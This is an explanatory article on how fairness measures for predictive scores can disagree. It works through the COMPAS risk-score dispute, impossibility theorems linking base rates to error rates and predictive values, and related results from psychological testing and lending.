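# When a group is disadvantaged by one measure of fairness and advantaged by another

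## How errors are counted, and the dispute over a court risk score

Courts, banks and hospitals often make decisions about people by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will repay, or a patient has a disease. Errors in these predictions may fall more heavily on one group than on another, and researchers have proposed many measures of fairness to detect this. Most of them compare some rate across groups, such as the share of harmless defendants whom a test marks as dangerous. On the same decisions, one group can fare worse than another by one measure and better by a second, which is called a reversal.

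The best-known case is a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. A newsroom and a software company studied the same records. The newsroom concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, and the company concluded that it was not. Their main figures hardly conflict, because they divided the errors by different totals.

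### What goes in the denominator

In a yes-or-no prediction, a positive is a person for whom the event being predicted actually happens, even if the event is bad. The positives are borrowers who repay when a lender is predicting repayment, and people who reoffend when a court is predicting reoffending. Often a system first computes a score, then predicts the event for everyone at or above a decision threshold.

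Comparing the prediction with what happened gives four possible results. In a true positive, the system predicted the event and it happened. In a false positive, the system predicted the event but it did not happen. In a false negative, the system predicted that the event would not happen, but it did. In a true negative, the system predicted that the event would not happen, and it did not.

Raw counts of these results are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, so researchers use rates. Each rate is a share of a particular set of people, and most of the confusion in this field comes from losing track of which set.

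| Rate | Of these people... | ...the share |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everyone in the group | for whom the event happens |
| False positive rate | those for whom the event does not happen | predicted positive |
| False negative rate | those for whom the event happens | predicted negative |
| Positive predictive value | those predicted positive | for whom the event happens |
| False omission rate | those predicted negative | for whom the event happens |

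The two error rates measure how often people with the same outcome receive a given prediction, while the last two rates measure how often people with the same prediction have a given outcome. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes these rates as conditional probabilities. With Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, the false positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) and the positive predictive value is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), so the prediction is the event in the first and the condition in the second. A judge looking at a score knows the prediction but not the outcome, so the predictive value bears directly on her decision. An error rate can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

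The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who turn out harmless, because the two have the same numerator and differ only in the denominator. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait. That quantity is one minus the positive predictive value, and in the COMPAS data it is lower for the group with the higher false positive rate.

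Another measure, the error ratio, is the number of false positives in a group divided by the number of false negatives. It shows which kind of error is more common in that group, but it is not a proportion of any set of people.

Requiring any one of these quantities to be equal across groups gives a criterion of fairness. Error-rate balance, which many writers call equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. Calibration within groups, used for scores with many levels, requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the event, whatever their group. A stronger form also requires this chance to equal the score, so that seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 are positives. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, counts eleven such criteria in the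 literature. He states them all in terms of expected rates, since two groups treated identically would still show small differences by luck.

### The counts from Broward County

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The software computes a score from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

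In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article on the score. It opens with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and had a juvenile record of misdemeanours; she scored 8. Vernon Prater, who is White and was 41, had shoplifted tools and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery; he scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary, which made her a false positive and him a false negative. Two cases chosen for an article cannot show how common either error is, so ProPublica had also assembled a dataset to measure this.

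ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Whether arrests are a good measure of offending is a separate dispute. They treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending because, according to the company's guide for users, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The counts for the two largest groups were as follows.

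| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score 5 or more, reoffended (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score 5 or more, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Score 4 or less, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Score 4 or less, did not reoffend (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

All the rates follow by division.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
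|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |
| False omission rate | 532 of 1,522 = 35.0% | 461 of 1,600 = 28.8% |
| Error ratio | 805 to 532 = 1.51 | 349 to 461 = 0.76 |

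The base rates, predictive values and false omission rates in the table are too high. ProPublica meant to keep only people whom it could follow for two years, but it applied that rule only to those who had not reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall base rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error does not affect false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes false negative rates. Its effect on the gaps between the races depends on how many of the extra reoffenders belong to each, so the small differences in the predictive rows are less reliable than the large ones in the error rows.

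### What each side made of them

ProPublica compared the score's error rates for Black and White defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were rated higher risk almost twice as often as White people. Among those who did reoffend, White people were rated low risk far more often than Black people. In ProPublica's regression, which held prior offences, age, sex and later reoffending constant, Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score.

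Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Its central complaint was that ProPublica had chosen statistics that do not account for the groups' different base rates, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still puts this complaint first. The company argued that the right test is whether a label is equally reliable for both groups, and by ProPublica's own count about 60 per cent of flagged defendants in each group reoffended. Northpointe did not deny the gap in error rates, but called it "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are spread differently.

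The company also accused ProPublica of presenting one kind of error as another, and it had a point. The table in the original article lists 44.9 per cent for Black defendants beside the label "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". Most readers would take this to mean that 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants labeled higher risk did not reoffend. ProPublica later made this mistake explicitly in its public reply to the company, where it wrote that 45 per cent of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, against 23 per cent of White ones. Those figures are the shares of non-reoffending defendants who had been labeled higher risk. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of White defendants did not reoffend, a smaller gap of four points in the opposite direction.

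A second defence came from three criminologists with no stake in the product. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) objected that Northpointe had built the scale for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica had tested it on people awaiting trial. They also objected that the reporters had merged three risk levels into two and ignored the established standards for detecting bias in a test. Under those standards, bias is judged by whether a given score goes with the same outcome in each group, and COMPAS did well by that measure. In the low category, 29 per cent of White and 35 per cent of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 53 and 56 per cent in the medium category and 73 and 75 per cent in the high category. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and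 colleagues (2016) found the same pattern for single scores. Of those who scored 7, 60 per cent of White and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended.

The objection about the sample is less damaging than it looks, at least on the question of who bore the errors. Broward County did give these scores to people awaiting trial, whatever Northpointe had designed them for. As for the three levels, Flores and colleagues reran the error tables counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending, and the gap remained. The false positive rate was then 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants, and the false negative rates were 62 and 80 per cent. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* calls the disparity in false positives "starker" at this cut-off. That is true of the ratio (about three to one, up from two to one), but the difference falls from about 20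 percentage points to 9.

The two camps' regressions also seem to contradict each other, for the same reason. ProPublica predicted the score from the later outcome and other facts, and found that race still mattered. This compares the scores of people who behaved alike, as an error rate does. Flores and colleagues predicted the outcome from the score, age and sex, and found that race then made no significant difference. This compares the behavior of people with similar scores, as a predictive value does. Flores and colleagues suggested that ProPublica had confused its independent and dependent variables. That seems too harsh, since the reporters were asking who gets high scores. But their regression cannot show that the score overstates anyone's risk, because two people with equal risk can have different outcomes, so holding the outcome constant does not hold the risk constant.

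In its technical reply, ProPublica also tried to answer the company in terms of what a score predicts, but it made an error. It wrote that a White defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score, though its own counts give 59 per cent for White defendants and 63 per cent for Black defendants. The mistake came from the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders flagged with a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged. The ratio is 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and a flag multiplies the odds of reoffending by that amount. It raises the odds for White defendants from 0.65 (966 reoffenders to 1,488 non-reoffenders) to 1.45, and for Black defendants from 1.06 to 1.70. A flag therefore raises the odds more for White defendants, but their odds remain lower because they started lower.

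In its better answer, ProPublica granted that the score might serve judges well but argued that it looks different to the people it rates, especially those it wrongly marks as future criminals. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

ProPublica also compared the share of defendants flagged with the share who reoffended. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, but the score flagged 59 per cent. Among White defendants, 39 per cent reoffended and the score flagged 35 per cent. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, thought this discrepancy had received too little notice, and found the gap in each group far too large to be due to chance. The gap follows from the error counts, because the number flagged minus the number who reoffended always equals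 false positives minus false negatives. The score flagged 273 more Black defendants than reoffended, and 112 fewer White defendants than reoffended. The ratios of false positives to false negatives, 1.51 for Black defendants and 0.76 for White defendants, carry the same information.

### Two kinds of reversal

People often say that COMPAS produced more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for White defendants. This makes it sound as if each group was treated badly in its own way. ProPublica encouraged this reading when it wrote that the score made mistakes about both groups "at roughly the same rate but in very different ways".

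For a defendant, though, a false negative is a benefit, because being labelled low risk improves his chances of release or a lighter sentence even though he goes on to reoffend. This happened to 48 per cent of White reoffenders and 28 per cent of Black reoffenders. The other 52 per cent of White reoffenders and 72 per cent of Black reoffenders were labelled higher risk. Among people who did not reoffend, 23 per cent of White defendants and 45 per cent of Black defendants were labelled higher risk. Black defendants were therefore about twenty percentage points more likely than White defendants to get the higher-risk label, whether or not they reoffended, so both error rates count against them.

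So the contrast between false positives and false negatives is a reversal only if every mistake about a group counts as unfavorable treatment of that group. That is the right way to count in some settings, such as cancer screening. A missed cancer is at least as bad for the patient as a false alarm, so a group with more false alarms and fewer missed cancers is worse off in one respect and better off in another. With COMPAS, the missed predictions may well have harmed somebody, such as the victim of the later crime, but they did not harm the defendant.

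The other kind of reversal, between error rates and predictive values, remains when the measures are judged from the defendant's standpoint. Among the defendants whom the score flagged, 41 per cent of White defendants did not reoffend, against 37 per cent of Black defendants. Among those it rated low risk, 35 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, against 29 per cent of White defendants, so a larger share of Black defendants benefited from a label that was too lenient. White defendants are worse off on both comparisons. The score for violent crime, which ProPublica tested separately, shows the same pattern. Its false positive rates were 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for White defendants, and its false negative rates were 38 and 63 per cent. Its positive predictive values were 21 and 17 per cent, and its false omission rates were 9 and 7 per cent.

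The predictive measures are weak evidence that COMPAS disadvantaged White defendants. For general reoffending, the gaps are four points in predictive value and six in false omissions, compared with about twenty in the error rates. If the true predictive values were equal, samples of this size would show a four-point gap about one time in twenty. The gap in false omissions is too wide to attribute to chance, but it depends on the rows that Barenstein's correction changes. Northpointe and its defenders never argued that White defendants were worse off, only that the score was about equally reliable for both races. The safest description is that the error rates show a large disadvantage for Black defendants, while the predictive measures are nearly equal, with a slight disadvantage for White defendants.

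By the end of 2016, four research groups had separately concluded that no imperfect score could have given Black and White defendants both equal error rates and equal predictive values. One of the researchers, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, tried changing the thresholds. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that she reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for White defendants but rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants, which widened the gap from four points to ten. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) traces this to the difference in base rates. Northpointe had no comment on the four groups' work, and Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

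## Why a difference in base rates produces reversals

Chouldechova traced the gaps in the Broward County scores to differing base rates. Similar gaps would appear even in a flawless score, and an invented example makes this easy to check by hand. The example also separates the effect of base rates from the effect of the risk distribution, which is how a group's members are spread across the possible scores.

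### A score that is right about both groups

Suppose a court uses a score with four levels to predict reoffending, so a positive is someone who reoffends. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, but A has more members with high scores. In both groups, the score at each level equals the share of people who reoffend, so one in ten of those who score 10 per cent reoffends. The court flags everyone who scores 60 per cent or above.

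| Score | Members of A | of whom reoffend | Members of B | of whom reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 300 | 90 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 330 |

The court flags 600 people in A, of whom 420 reoffend, and 300 people in B, of whom 200 reoffend. The reoffending rate among those flagged is therefore 70% in A and about 67% in B.

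| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 330 of 1,000 = 33% |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 = 36% | 100 of 670 = 14.9% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 500 = 16% | 130 of 330 = 39.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 420 of 600 = 70% | 200 of 300 = 66.7% |
| False omission rate | 80 of 400 = 20% | 130 of 700 = 18.6% |

If a flag leads to detention, A does much worse on the error rates. The court detains 36 per cent of A's harmless members and 14.9 per cent of B's, and A's reoffenders are also less likely to escape detention. B does slightly worse on the predictive measures. A third of B's flagged members are harmless, against 30 per cent of A's, and a smaller share of B's unflagged members are reoffenders who avoided detention by mistake. This is the Broward County pattern, and here it occurs even though the score has no flaw.

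The error rates differ because harmless people in A tend to have higher scores than harmless people in B. More than half of B's harmless members (360 of 670) score 10, but only 180 of A's 500 do. Another 180 of A's harmless members score 60 or 80. At a score of 60, four people in ten are harmless and the court cannot tell which four, so a group with many members at that score will have many harmless members detained. The predictive values differ because the average risk among flagged people is slightly higher in A, where half of them score 80, compared with a third in B.

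The same numbers can describe lending if the event is repayment and the lender grants a loan to everyone who scores 60 or above. Now B does worse on the error rates, because the lender refuses 39.4 per cent of the people in B who would have repaid and only 16 per cent of those in A. Yet 33.3 per cent of B's borrowers default, compared with 30 per cent of A's. Someone who looked only at the default rates might conclude that the lender had been too lenient with B.

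### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The rates in the table are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN positives, and a share 1 − FNR of them are true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the false positive rate (FPR). The result is the identity that Chouldechova stated in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

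FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.43 × 0.84 = 0.36 for group A and 0.49 × 0.50 × 0.61 = 0.15 for group B. The first factor is the odds of the event in the group. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of these odds. A's odds are about twice B's, so A's false positive rate would have to be about twice B's. The identity holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions, whether a person or a program made them.

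One exception is a test that never flags a harmless person. Its predictive value is 100 per cent and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. If it misses half of the people it should flag in each group, the error rates and predictive values are equal across groups, even though the test is far from perfect. But the false omission rates still differ. In groups with base rates of 50 and 33 per cent, they are 33 and 20 per cent.

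In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. A score can meet the following three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first is that the score is calibrated within groups in the stronger sense, so that a score of 30 per cent means a 30 per cent chance. The second is that positives have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negatives do. The last two conditions correspond to equal error rates, but they use the scores themselves and need no threshold.

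The proof is short. Write y for the average score of a group's positives and x for the average score of its negatives. In a calibrated score, the scores of all members add up to the number of positives, because ten people at 10 per cent include one positive on average, and the same reasoning applies at every level. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

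In the example, A's positives average 64 per cent and its negatives 36, while B's positives average 50.6 and its negatives 24.3. The ratio x/(1 − y) is therefore 1 for A and 0.49 for B, which equals each group's odds. If both groups had the same x and the same y, they would also have the same odds and hence the same base rate, unless y = 1 and x = 0, in which case the ratio is undefined and the score is perfect.

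When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it does not necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it can by giving everyone the same score, equal to the common base rate. This score meets all three conditions but does not distinguish between people. They also prove an approximate version of the theorem, in which a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

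*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how large the violations must be. Its identity covers any score that is calibrated over the whole population, even if it is miscalibrated within a group. It adds up the gap in average scores among positives, the gap among negatives, and the miscalibration between groups, giving more weight to gaps that involve many people from both groups. The sum equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. In the four-score example, the mean squared error is 0.17, and A makes up 60 per cent of the positives and 43 per cent of the negatives. The sum is therefore 0.030, with 0.013 from the gap among positives and 0.017 from the gap among negatives.

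A more accurate score therefore leaves less total disparity to spread across the measures of fairness. On the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard methods for making predictions fairer. The methods that reduced one gap tended to increase another, and the total grew as accuracy fell. But the total is a net figure, so it can be small when large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

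They also found that the conflict depends on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose instead that the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10 per cent of the lower half and 90 per cent of the upper half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups then have very different average outcomes and the score is imperfect, yet it is calibrated in both groups and gives people with the same outcome the same score.

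Adding more measures does not resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite list of criteria that compare averages between the groups still leaves some further criterion violated, even when base rates are equal. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because it counts every possible difference between the groups' data as a violation of some criterion, including many differences that would trouble nobody.

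### Which group does worse on which measure

These theorems show that some measure must differ between groups with different base rates, but not which measure or which group it will disadvantage. In Chouldechova's identity, for example, B could have a higher false positive rate than A if B's predictive value were low enough. Elzayn and Goldin's identity narrows the possibilities. If the score is calibrated within both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher average score among positives, among negatives, or both.

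Determining the direction of every measure also requires knowing how each group's scores are distributed. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, found that it is enough for the two distributions to have a monotone likelihood ratio, a condition many real scores appear to meet. This means that the share of group A with a given score, divided by the share of group B with that score, never falls as the score rises. In the example, this ratio rises at every step.

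| Score | Share of A | Share of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 3.00 |

Camp's theorem also requires a mild form of calibration. A given score must correspond to the same risk in both groups, and higher scores must correspond to higher risk. The score need not equal the risk, so a scale from 1 to 10 can qualify.

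Under these two conditions, at any threshold with members of each group on both sides, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share of its members flagged, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Its positive predictive value and false omission rate are at least as high as the other group's. The positive predictive values can be equal only if the ratio or the risk is constant above the threshold, and the false omission rates can be equal only if the ratio or the risk is constant below it. Conversely, under the same conditions, a strict difference in any one of these rates implies a difference in base rates, and therefore all the other inequalities.

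The theorem also gives minimum sizes for some of the gaps. The base rates in the example are 50 and 33 per cent, a ratio of 1.52, and the shares of negatives are 67 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.34. Camp proved that either B's false negative rate is at least 1.52 times A's, or A's false positive rate is at least 1.34 times B's, or both. Both are true here, with ratios of 2.46 and 2.41. Similarly, either A's flagged share is at least 1.52 times B's, or B's unflagged share is at least 1.34 times A's, or both. Here these ratios are 2 and 1.75.

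At each score, the number of positives in a group is the number of people times the risk. The risk at a given score is the same in both groups, so the ratio of A's positives to B's equals the ratio of A's people to B's, which rises with the score. A larger share of A's positives therefore lies above any threshold, and A has the lower false negative rate. The same argument applied to the negatives gives A the higher false positive rate. The ratio of A's people to B's also rises among those above the threshold, so A's flagged members are concentrated at higher scores and have a higher average risk, which gives A the higher positive predictive value. The same reasoning below the threshold gives A the higher false omission rate.

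Which bounds hold depends on where the ratio crosses 1. If the ratio is below 1 at the threshold, it is also below 1 at every lower score, so B has more missed positives per head than A. B also has fewer positives per head, so its false negative rate is larger than A's by at least a factor of the ratio of the base rates. If the ratio is above 1 at the threshold, A has more false positives per head, and the bound on the false positive rate follows in the same way. In the example, the ratio crosses 1 at the threshold, between 30 and 60, so both bounds hold.

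The gaps in the predictive measures have no such minimum and can shrink to zero. This helps to explain why the Broward County data showed large differences in error rates but small differences in predictive value. Camp found that the ratio of Black to White defendants rose with the COMPAS score, that the score was roughly calibrated for both groups, and that both bounds on the error rates held at ProPublica's threshold. He also cites work by Gaebler and Goel, who found monotone ratios in models of reoffending, loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions. An assessor can check the condition directly because it concerns the model's scores, not anyone's true risk.

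### An earlier result from psychological testing

Psychologists had derived the same pattern from a different idea of what makes a test unbiased. They treat a test score as a noisy measurement of an ability that can't be observed directly. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. It has selection invariance if it is equally accurate in every group, meaning that its error rates, positive predictive value and false omission rate are the same. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts proved in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008) that measurement invariance generally rules out selection invariance. They reported that several colleagues had expected measurement invariance to guarantee it.

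Their main case has two groups whose abilities follow normal distributions with equal spread but different averages. A candidate is suitable if her ability is above one cut-off, and the test accepts her if her score is above another. A positive here is a suitable candidate, so acceptance is a benefit. In the group with the higher average, the test rejects a smaller share of suitable candidates and accepts a larger share of unsuitable ones. Suitable candidates also make up a larger share of both the people it accepts and the people it rejects. These four differences have the same directions as in Camp's theorem.

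Borsboom and colleagues explain the result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining subgroups changes a pattern that holds in each of them. Suppose every candidate is suitable and has an ability of either 1 or 2. Because of random error, the test rejects 16 per cent of candidates at ability 1 and 2 per cent at ability 2, regardless of group. In the lower group, 80 per cent of candidates are at ability 1, compared with 20 per cent in the higher group. The test therefore rejects about 13 per cent of the lower group's suitable candidates and 5 per cent of the higher group's. It treats candidates of equal ability identically, but a larger share of the lower group's suitable candidates are close to the cut-off, where mistakes are common.

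Measurement invariance requires people of equal ability to have the same chance of a given score whichever group they belong to, while calibration requires people with equal scores to have the same chance of the outcome. Borsboom and colleagues cite earlier proofs by the psychologist Roger Millsap that when groups differ in ability, a test that measures equally well in both cannot also predict equally well in both, except in a few unusual cases. The two accounts therefore define an unbiased test in conflicting ways, but both definitions lead to unequal error rates.

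The 2008 paper's treatment of groups with unequal spread contained an error. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, found that two of its inequalities pointed the wrong way and that it had overlooked the role of the cut-off for suitability. The result depends on how far each group's average lies above this cut-off, measured in units of the group's own spread. This distance determines what share of the group is suitable, so the comparison is one of base rates. They also showed that the result holds for many distributions besides the normal one, and for any test on which the chance of acceptance rises with ability.

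In the corrected version, only half of the pattern is guaranteed when the groups have unequal spread. If the group with the higher base rate also has the wider spread, the test will reject a smaller share of that group's suitable candidates than of the other group's, and a larger share of those it accepts will be suitable. If the group with the lower base rate has the wider spread, the test will accept a smaller share of that group's unsuitable candidates, and a smaller share of those it rejects will be suitable. In each case, the other two measures may favor either group.

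### People far from the threshold

All these rates are averages over people on one side of a threshold, so they can depend on many people who are nowhere near it. This dependence is called infra-marginality, because a marginal person is someone at the threshold, for whom a slightly different standard would change the decision. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit Ian Ayres with the first detailed discussion of the problem, in 2002, and illustrate it with police searches.

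Suppose some White drivers have a 1 per cent chance of carrying contraband and the rest a 75 per cent chance, while for Black drivers the chances are 1 and 50 per cent. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. They find contraband in 75 per cent of their searches of White drivers and 50 per cent of those of Black drivers. Officers applied the same standard to everyone, but the lower success rate makes it look as though they searched Black drivers on weaker grounds.

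Averages can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. In another of their examples, officers search blue drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is at least 25 per cent, but search red drivers only when the risk is at least 30 per cent, so blue drivers face the harsher standard. Yet officers search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39 per cent of the red drivers they search and 44 per cent of the blue. Both comparisons wrongly suggest discrimination against the red group because risk varies more widely among blue drivers, which puts more of them far above or far below the thresholds.

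Error rates have the same weakness, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Suppose the police in the four-score example begin arresting many more members of group A for minor offences, bringing 1,000 more people with a score of 10 before the court, 900 of them harmless. The court flags none of them and treats everyone else as before. A now has 1,400 harmless members instead of 500, so its false positive rate falls from 36 to 12.9 per cent, which is below B's 14.9. By this measure, the court has become fairer to A because the police arrested more of A's members. Camp uses a similar example, set in a hypothetical county, to argue that error rates can hide an injustice elsewhere in the system.

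A court could equalise the false positive rates in the original example by using different standards for the two groups. To raise B's rate to A's 36 per cent, it would have to flag about two thirds of B's members who score 30, while releasing every member of A with the same score. B's predictive value would then fall from 67 to 52 per cent. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. If every detention does the same harm and every prevented crime brings the same benefit, the best rule uses one threshold for everybody, but if false positive rates must also be equal, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group. The proof does not establish whether fairness requires equal thresholds.

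### When the pattern breaks

The extra arrests in group A also break Camp's pattern. They lower A's base rate to 30 per cent, below B's 33, so under the pattern A should now have the higher false negative rate. But A's false negative rate is 30 per cent and B's is 39.4, so A has the lower rate for both kinds of error. The theorem does not apply because the likelihood ratio is no longer monotone. A now has a larger share of its members than B does at both 10 and 80, and a smaller share in between, so the ratio falls and then rises.

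A group can also have the higher rate for both kinds of error. Suppose the score predicts a disease and there is also a group C of 900 people, of whom 300 score 30 and 600 score 60. Half of the group has the disease, the same base rate as in A, and the score is again exactly right.

| | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 240 of 450 = 53.3% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 90 of 450 = 20% |
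| Positive predictive value | 70% | 360 of 600 = 60% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 90 of 300 = 30% |

C does worse on every measure, even though the score is calibrated, the threshold is the same for both groups and the base rates are equal. If a false alarm and a missed disease both harm the patient, C is simply disadvantaged and there is no reversal. C does worse because the score carries less information about it. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a common gauge of this, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 50 per cent for a useless score and 100 per cent for a perfect one. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 79 per cent for A and B but 63 per cent for C.

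C may differ from A only in its records. If doctors had less information about A's members, some of the people who now score 10 or 80 would score nearer the middle, and A could have exactly C's distribution. Under Camp's conditions, a difference in base rates cannot make both error rates higher in one group, because it moves them in opposite directions. When both are higher, either the score is not calibrated or the groups' scores are distributed in a way that doesn't meet those conditions.

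Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, built a model that combines the effects of base rates and information. In her model a lender estimates each applicant's ability to repay. The estimates are the best possible on the available data, and they don't use group membership. For an applicant with true ability a, from a group with average ability μ, the expected score is

(1 − γ)μ + γa

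where γ is the share of the variation in ability within the group that the data explain. The less the data explain, the closer the score lies to the group's average. Take two applicants with ability 1, one from a group that averages 0 and the other from a group that averages −1. If γ is one half in both groups, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0, so the lender is more likely to refuse the second applicant, who is just as able to repay. If better data raise γ to 0.8 in the second group, her expected score rises to 0.6. With these numbers, the lender approves roughly equal shares of the creditworthy applicants in the two groups.

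Reich also proved that a lower-average group can have at least as large a share of its creditworthy applicants approved as a higher-average group only if at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that the lower-average group makes up a larger share of approved applicants than of creditworthy ones, which a lender can bring about by lowering its threshold for that group. The second is that the lender's decisions are more informative about that group, with a positive predictive value at least as high and a lower false omission rate.

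Reich tested the idea on a US household survey, in which 93 per cent of people with some education beyond high school kept up with rent, mortgage and utility bills, and 89 per cent of the others did. A score based only on assets, debts and income approved a smaller share of reliable payers in the less educated group at every threshold. She then added much more data about that group alone. At many thresholds this raised the share of its reliable payers who were approved, though lowering the group's threshold would have raised it more. The extra data helped most when the lender was selective. When the lender approved nearly everyone, the extra data could push more of the group's members below the threshold than above it.

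## Recorded reversals in testing, lending, medicine and face recognition

Reversals also appear in real data from outside the criminal courts. Differences in base rates explain much of the pattern in admission tests and credit scores, and are one of several possible causes in chest X-rays. In face recognition, reversals instead occur because the scores themselves run higher for some groups than for others.

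### Admission and employment tests

Psychologists in the United States took up the problem of test bias in the 1960s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had drawn attention to the tests that employers and colleges used. In 1968 T. Anne Cleary proposed a rule based on the regression line, which predicts average later performance at each test score. Under her rule, a test is biased if one group regularly does better or worse than the line predicts. Cleary applied the rule to the SAT at three racially integrated colleges. At two of them she found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and White students. At the third, the line for White students predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

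Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass this check and still exclude many capable people. He proposed that colleges and employers set cut-offs so that each group's share of acceptances matched its share of the people who would succeed. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), a history of the debate, counts this among the first quantitative criteria of fairness in testing. ProPublica followed the same idea when it compared the share of defendants flagged with the share who reoffended.

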